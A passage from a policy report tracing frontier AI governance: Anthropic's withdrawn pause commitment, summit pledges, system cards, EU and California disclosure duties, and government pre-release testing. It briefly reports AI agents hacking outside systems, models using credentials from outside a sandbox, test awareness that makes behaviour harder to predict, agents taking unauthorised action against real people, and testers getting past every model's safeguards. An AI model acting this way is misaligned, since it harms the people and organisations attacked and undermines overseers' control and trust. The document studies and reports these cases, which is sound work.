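Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies are complying with SB 53 in less dramatic cases. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these will be anonymous and will combine information from different companies. They may show how often companies report incidents, but not which companies followed their frameworks.

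## The promise to stop development when safeguards fall short

Thresholds, safeguards and published frameworks have passed from company policies into law. The promise behind them, to stop work on a model if its safeguards are not ready, has made much less progress. Anthropic made that promise in 2023, 16 companies made a version of it in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026.

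In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The pause would apply whenever the company could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. In Seoul, companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

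Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which became broader over time, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

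### Why stopping alone is costly

Suppose companies A and B are each ready to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each needs six more months to build adequate safeguards. If both wait, neither gains on the other. If only A waits, B has six months to win A's customers and use its new model to build the next one. A's restraint also does little to stop terrorists, who can use B's unguarded model instead. So if A expects B to release its model, A has a strong reason to do the same, and B can reason the same way about A.

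The case for waiting alone is stronger when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, because each model is then a separate risk and company A removes one of the two by holding its own back. A company that justifies a release by pointing to its rivals therefore has a better argument when the danger is weapons than when it is loss of control.

### The thresholds due in Paris

The Seoul pledge could not work without thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the level at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" before the French summit of February 2025. The day after the companies made this pledge, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps people make chemical weapons or evades human oversight, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI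 risks* (2024). They aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement.

Most of the companies that published frameworks included thresholds of their own, but the governments did not agree on any shared ones in Paris.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how France instead renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund. Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks had to organise their own sessions in hotels around the city. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain, which had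 started the summits, refused to sign the final statement, partly because the statement did not adequately address national security.

Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the original safety agenda and was plainly disappointed, but his explanation is convincing. Governments wanted to show that they were accelerating AI, and safety researchers had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. The Seoul plan was also easy to abandon, because governments had promised only to work on proposals and the next host could choose another subject.

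### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had already dropped a related promise in March 2025, according to its changelog. It had promised to define ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards that May, it had set thresholds for ASL-4 but had not defined those tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported.

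Anthropic went much further in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards for levels well beyond its current models, but kept the safeguards it already had. It also separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought every frontier developer should do. The table shows three of the four abilities Anthropic listed.

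| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with a basic technical background make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument, but covering well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
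| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research better security, log all critical AI development, and publish reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers state attackers, malicious insiders and the model's own goals |

The second column lists activities that Anthropic can carry out whether or not they make the model safe enough. The third column describes the result that would make it safe enough, which Anthropic no longer promises to achieve alone.

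Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but says are not "hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A report must have an outside review only if it covers a model at the level in the table's last row and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

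Anthropic still promises to delay a model of that kind if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have made their own models safe, in which case it must match them. Both situations are likely to be uncommon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders also seldom have strong evidence about a rival's safeguards.

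The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can acknowledge in a Risk Report that a model poses significant risks and still justify releasing it. Because each company sets its own thresholds, Anthropic could argue that a risk is not "intolerable" if rivals' models already pose it. If other companies adopted that reading, the pledge would almost never require any of them to stop.

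### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too ambiguous for that. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although passing did not show that the risk was high. Even a large laboratory trial left the question open, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

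Anthropic also found the American government more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements without help. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused under these conditions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, and changed its policy in anticipation, before any threshold had forced it to choose.

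Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold, so a promise to pause can distort the tests that would trigger the pause.

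### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people had understood the policy as binding. In a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger promoted such policies to people campaigning for a pause. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not explained when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise.

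Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about careers, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also pointed out that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of responsible scaling. METR, in its original explanation of the idea, had suggested letting a company continue if others were rushing ahead, as long as it openly admitted the danger. Hubinger maintained that he had described where the limits were and had not said that they would never change.

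Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy, which it had always been free to revise. But the old exception applied only if someone else was about to cross a threshold without adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change is too substantial to call an ordinary update to a "living document."

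Some critics of the change did not want the old policy back. Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than quietly break it later. He worried that Anthropic could now excuse almost any release by pointing to its competitors, and that its example would leave others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund similarly feared that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would drop the promise too, but without adopting the new reports.

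Anthropic never paused under the old policy, but the possibility of a pause had some effect. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many parts of the company to work together to block requests for help with weapons, and he doubts they would have done this as well without it. The Roadmap is meant to provide similar pressure, but Anthropic can miss a Roadmap goal and still release the model.

Later versions restored little of the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, a revision it described as mostly a clarification. By July its policy read that it "would strongly consider pausing". In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, on which its promises to delay depend. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if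 overall AI progress roughly doubles and automation is a plausible cause. The threshold would not apply if AI tools sped up research enormously but overall progress stayed steady.

### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

The debate changed after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns. Evidently, companies were still willing to stop for a particular problem without having firmly promised to.

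On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He thought regulation would work best because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. In the meantime, he wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

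Companies A and B would each wait only if the other did, so a joint limit would solve their problem. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, since endorsing the same idea in public is not necessarily one. The suit may still discourage companies from making the conditional promises that would be easiest to keep. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

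Other critics doubted that AI companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that the proposed rules would burden newcomers and protect established companies. The same rules could both reduce risk and preserve Anthropic's lead, so Anthropic's interest in them does not determine whether they are a good idea.

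On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

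Amodei called the training delay substantial, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors don't have to wait. Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although the stock had been trading for only eleven days and could have risen for other reasons.

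### Whether any law requires a company to stop

No American law on frontier AI sets a level of danger at which a company must stop development, and New York dropped its proposed ban on releasing high-risk models. California's SB 53 requires companies to have a safety framework. A company that promises in its framework to pause development could face a penalty for breaking that promise, which gives it a reason to leave the promise out.

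European rules come closer to an enforceable requirement to stop. The EU Code of Practice makes release depend on a company's own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can order a model off the EU market whatever the company has promised. However, the Commission has to decide to use that power, and a withdrawal order cannot undo harm that has already happened.

The American government has intervened at least once without a standing rule of this kind. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Courts could also intervene, since the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models.

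Amodei's November essay proposes a law for every company that is much closer to Anthropic's original promise. The law would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported much of this but doubted that required tests and risk reports would have enough force, because a company could follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. The new Democratic majorities may be more willing to legislate, but the White House could still oppose them.

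## Model cards, system cards and documentation duties

Lawmakers have had more success requiring companies to publish documents about their models than requiring them to stop work on a model, probably in part because publishing costs far less. The practice began in 2018, when researchers, mostly at Google, proposed that every machine-learning model should come with a one- or two-page description. By 2026 some companies were publishing reports of several hundred pages, and the EU and California required certain kinds of documentation.

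### The original model card

Before model cards, people who wanted to use a model had no standard way to find out how well it worked, or for whom. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that these faults became known only after the models were in use.

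"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most distinctive requirement is to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of traits such as age and sex. Suppose a face detector works for 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and for 99% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is about 97%, which hides the lower accuracy for that group.

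Mitchell and her co-authors, eight of whom were at Google, did not require a card to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they allowed its description of the training data to be minimal. They expected cards to benefit companies by making it easier for customers to compare models.

Uptake of model cards was uneven. A study cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had one.

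### From model cards to system cards

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk depends on the data, the model and the product together. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology and hacking tasks. A description of the model alone would omit those safeguards, which are the difference that matters most to someone worried about misuse.

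OpenAI included an early system card, for GPT-4, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card describes dangers such as convincing falsehoods and advice on illegal acts, and what OpenAI did about them before release. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were limited and in some cases "brittle".

The November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes much more testing. Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. METR, Frontier Design and the UK's AI safety institute also tested the model before release.

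In another exercise, teams of experts used the model to work on a biology problem. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

A model card helped customers decide whether to use a model, whereas a 2026 system card also has to justify the company's decision to release it. Anthropic uses the card to explain why it concluded that the model has not crossed the next thresholds in the company's safety framework, which gives critics something specific to dispute. Mowshowitz rejected the conclusion on automated AI research because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He accepted the conclusion on biology but complained that Anthropic had not explained what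 result would have changed it.

Longer cards omit some information that shorter ones included. The card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, but *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the release, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The original model card had a place for most of these. Test results may also become less informative. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the 5.2 models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

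### From public promises to legal duties

The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code both called for public reports on subjects that closely match the model card's sections on intended use, results and caveats. OpenAI had already covered these subjects for GPT-4.

California's SB 53 refers by name to the company practice of publishing system cards and model cards. A frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer can put all this in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", according to the text AGORA reproduces.

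The legal minimum is low, however. An analysis for the California State Assembly observed that the bill set no specific standards for what companies disclose. A few pages could satisfy the law, and Anthropic's card goes far beyond what it requires. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

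Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to provide different information to regulators, businesses and the public. Regulators can request a technical file on the model. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information without having to ask. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

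The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the minimum contents of the file for regulators, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the file for business customers. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice can record both sets of information on one form. The table compares these European requirements with the original model card and SB 53.

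| Information | Model card, 2018 | EU, for regulators | EU, for business customers | SB 53, for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact for questions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Type of model | Yes | Yes, with size as a range | No |
| Results for different groups of people | Yes | Not specifically | No | No |
| Training data | Where possible | Type, origin, amount and selection | Type, origin and processing | No |
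| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests for severe risks | No | For models with systemic risk | No | Summary, from large developers |

These requirements omit the most distinctive part of the model card, separate performance results for different groups. The closest European equivalent is a description of how the company looked for biases in its training data. As documentation passed from researchers to companies and then to legislators, its main subject changed from unequal performance to severe risks.

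The fields for computing power and energy probably did not come from company practice, since the original model card did not include them and leading companies were not routinely publishing them. One likely source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that has scored companies on such disclosures since October 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the AI Act's transparency requirements incorporated the first edition. They are describing their own project's influence, but Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the Index, also worked on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

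Regulators are still working out how to measure energy use. The Commission has procured a study on the subject, which may also lead to an energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

### Why most of the European file is confidential

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may receive each item. The AI Office can ask for a model's exact number of parameters, while national authorities and business customers get a range. Companies report the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, only to regulators. Even regulators must request the information, explain why they need it, and treat it as confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this approach with SB 53, which requires companies to publish their reports.

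Regulators can demand more detail when the information stays confidential. A company that would never tell competitors how much data it used may tell an official who is forbidden to pass it on. Regulators can also check figures against internal records, which the public cannot do. But outside researchers cannot check a confidential file for errors or tell whether officials have asked for it.

Companies had begun publishing less about their models before the Act was agreed. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. The Act allowed regulators to obtain such information but gave companies little reason to start publishing it again.

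### Late and missing cards

Companies have sometimes released models without accompanying documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies argued that the usual practice did not apply to their release, not that cards were unnecessary, which is evidence of an existing norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test.

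SB 53 would make both excuses harder to use. Its computing threshold applies regardless of how a company describes its model. A report is due when outsiders first get access to the model, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company might claim this exception for an "experimental" release, but the claim would be weak if millions of customers were using the model for ordinary work.

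A model card can also be published on time but omit information the law requires. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the EU's duty to summarise training data took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both companies described the data very briefly in their model cards, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged these descriptions far less detailed than the official template requires.

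### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their models are safe. It has 100 indicators in three groups: what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release. Researchers decide whether a company has disclosed enough to satisfy each indicator, then let the company respond before finalising its score.

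| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025 both exaggerate how much companies changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which prompted many to disclose information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral AI's by 37, although Mistral did not submit a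 report in 2025, which probably lowered its score.

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored highest with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

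Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but this does not show that signing made them more open. The models in the 2025 edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, came out before companies began signing the Code that summer. Because the Index mostly records what companies did when disclosure was voluntary, it also cannot show whether legal duties improved disclosure.

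### What changed when enforcement began

Training-data summaries are a better test, because the duty to publish them applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Tech Policy Press suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

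By the first week of August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Later that month the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By December the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including ones from Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, and from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. In August the Lab had found only one from a Chinese company.

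Some of this growth reflects new models and more searching, but the timing strongly suggests that enforcement mattered. The Lab still lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but don't have one.

The quality has improved much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was on time, dated the day before the model went on the European market. Under the template, OpenAI was supposed to list the most relevant internet domains that its crawler had visited. It gave categories instead, such as "legal and government resources", and named no website. It described the amount of training text only as more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the highest range on the form. The Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

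Companies responded similarly to AB 2013, a separate California law on training data. According to Goodwin (2026), OpenAI disclosed only that its data included material that "may be protected by copyright" and material in the public domain.

Pleias, a small French developer, earned top grades from the Lab, so the European template is workable. But large companies risk more by answering precisely. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a list of websites could help future plaintiffs.

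## Testing of models by governments before release

Most of the test results in a system card come from the company that built the model, and readers usually have to take those results on trust. AI safety institutes can check some of them before a model's release, but only if the company gives them access. The British institute began such tests in early 2024, and the American one made its first agreements with companies that August. By May 2026 five leading American developers had agreed to take part. The practice has continued through a change of government in both countries, although the American public now learns much less about the results.

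### What access involves

Testers need one version of a model to measure what it can do and another to measure its safeguards. They can learn little about whether a model could write a hacking tool if it is trained to refuse such requests, so they want the refusals switched off when they test hacking ability. To test the safeguards, they need the version that customers will get. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards.

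The version that testers receive may also be unfinished. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center found early versions ineffective at copying themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the Center never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills, and could not fine-tune the model to draw out more of its abilities.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and other testers limit how much computing power an agent can use in a test. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, so a test that allows too little time or computing power can make a model look safer than it is.

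The terms also determine what testers can publish. When AISI released its first technical results in May 2024, it identified the models only by colour, but it now names the models it tests.

Neither institute can stop a release. For now, testers can only tell the company and other officials what they found. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible next step called "release gate regulation", in which a regulator could demand more tests or safeguards before authorising a risky model.

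Government testing before release may make models safer. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for ways around a model's safeguards and works with developers to fix them. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general way past the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and companies might have made the same improvements without AISI's help.

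A government that wants access to dangerous models has to protect the public from its own tests, which can cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other organisations rely on. AISI has since tightened its security.

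### The Bletchley promise

At first, companies chose their own outside testers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley summit that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta, joined governments in supporting tests of the next generation of models before and after release. Their statement did not specify which models companies would share, how early, or on what terms.

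The United States used its legal powers more narrowly. *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (Boak, 2024) describes a rule in President Biden's executive order that required major developers to give the Commerce Department their safety test results. The rule did not give officials the models to test for themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so their access to models has since depended on agreements with companies.

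AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything close to access before release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through a separate process in every country.

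The charge that companies broke a promise is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic, which Sunak had named in June 2023, than against Meta, which had joined only the vaguer statement at Bletchley. AISI may also have caused some of the delay, since it was still hiring and its technical team did not pass 30 researchers until around May 2024. In June 2024, Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing it.

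### The 2024 agreements and the international network

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. In August the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

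The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They published the results in November and December 2024, when customers were already using both models.

Clegg's complaint about separate national processes was valid. If ten governments each test a model in their own way, the company faces ten sets of requests, and the results may differ only because the methods do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, set out to develop common methods. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belfield's list from two months earlier included Germany and Italy but not Kenya.

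A testing exercise that Singapore led in early 2025 shows how hard it is to establish common methods. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two models whose weights anyone could download. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers.

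The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The AI judge's reliability varied too, so a government that relied on it alone might not notice that a model was less safe in the country's own language. The participants concluded that testers need translations suited to the local culture, well-tested instructions for AI judges and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

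In July 2025 AISI announced another joint exercise, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, and focused more on how to run such tests than on how particular models scored. The network named nine participants, not including the United States.

These exercises brought methods closer together without giving any member access to more unreleased models.

By February 2026 the network had renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. The new name probably makes cooperation easier, since governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on how dangerous it is. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

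### The American institute since 2025

The Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" that officials had justified on national security grounds. But CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and continued to test models for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also began to assess foreign AI systems.

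On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part, but that claim leaves out Meta.

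CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It is unclear how many models CAISI tested before release, because it may have evaluated some more than once and its agreements also cover tests after release. Officials did not disclose which models they had tested, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, but OpenAI confirmed that it had provided GPT-5.5 before launch.

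While the White House was completing an executive order on AI security, officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement. In June, after President Trump signed the order, they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, adds that CAISI continued to test models internally. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The public may therefore occasionally learn about CAISI's work through British publications, though perhaps only when the model is foreign.

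The institute has also struggled to keep a director. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting the job. His successor resigned after a few months. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the institute still had no permanent head and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The institute's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

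OpenAI has repeatedly urged the government to strengthen the institute. The company may want better tests, but it may also prefer a civilian agency it knows to a security agency that could slow its releases.

### The June 2026 order

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave US security agencies a much larger role. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. A later draft gave officials access to a model for 90 days, which the final order cut to 30.

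The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary process with three parts. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

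The government could receive a model much earlier than 30 days before public release, although news reports often describe the access that way. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government's 30 days would start at the end of January, three months before the public release.

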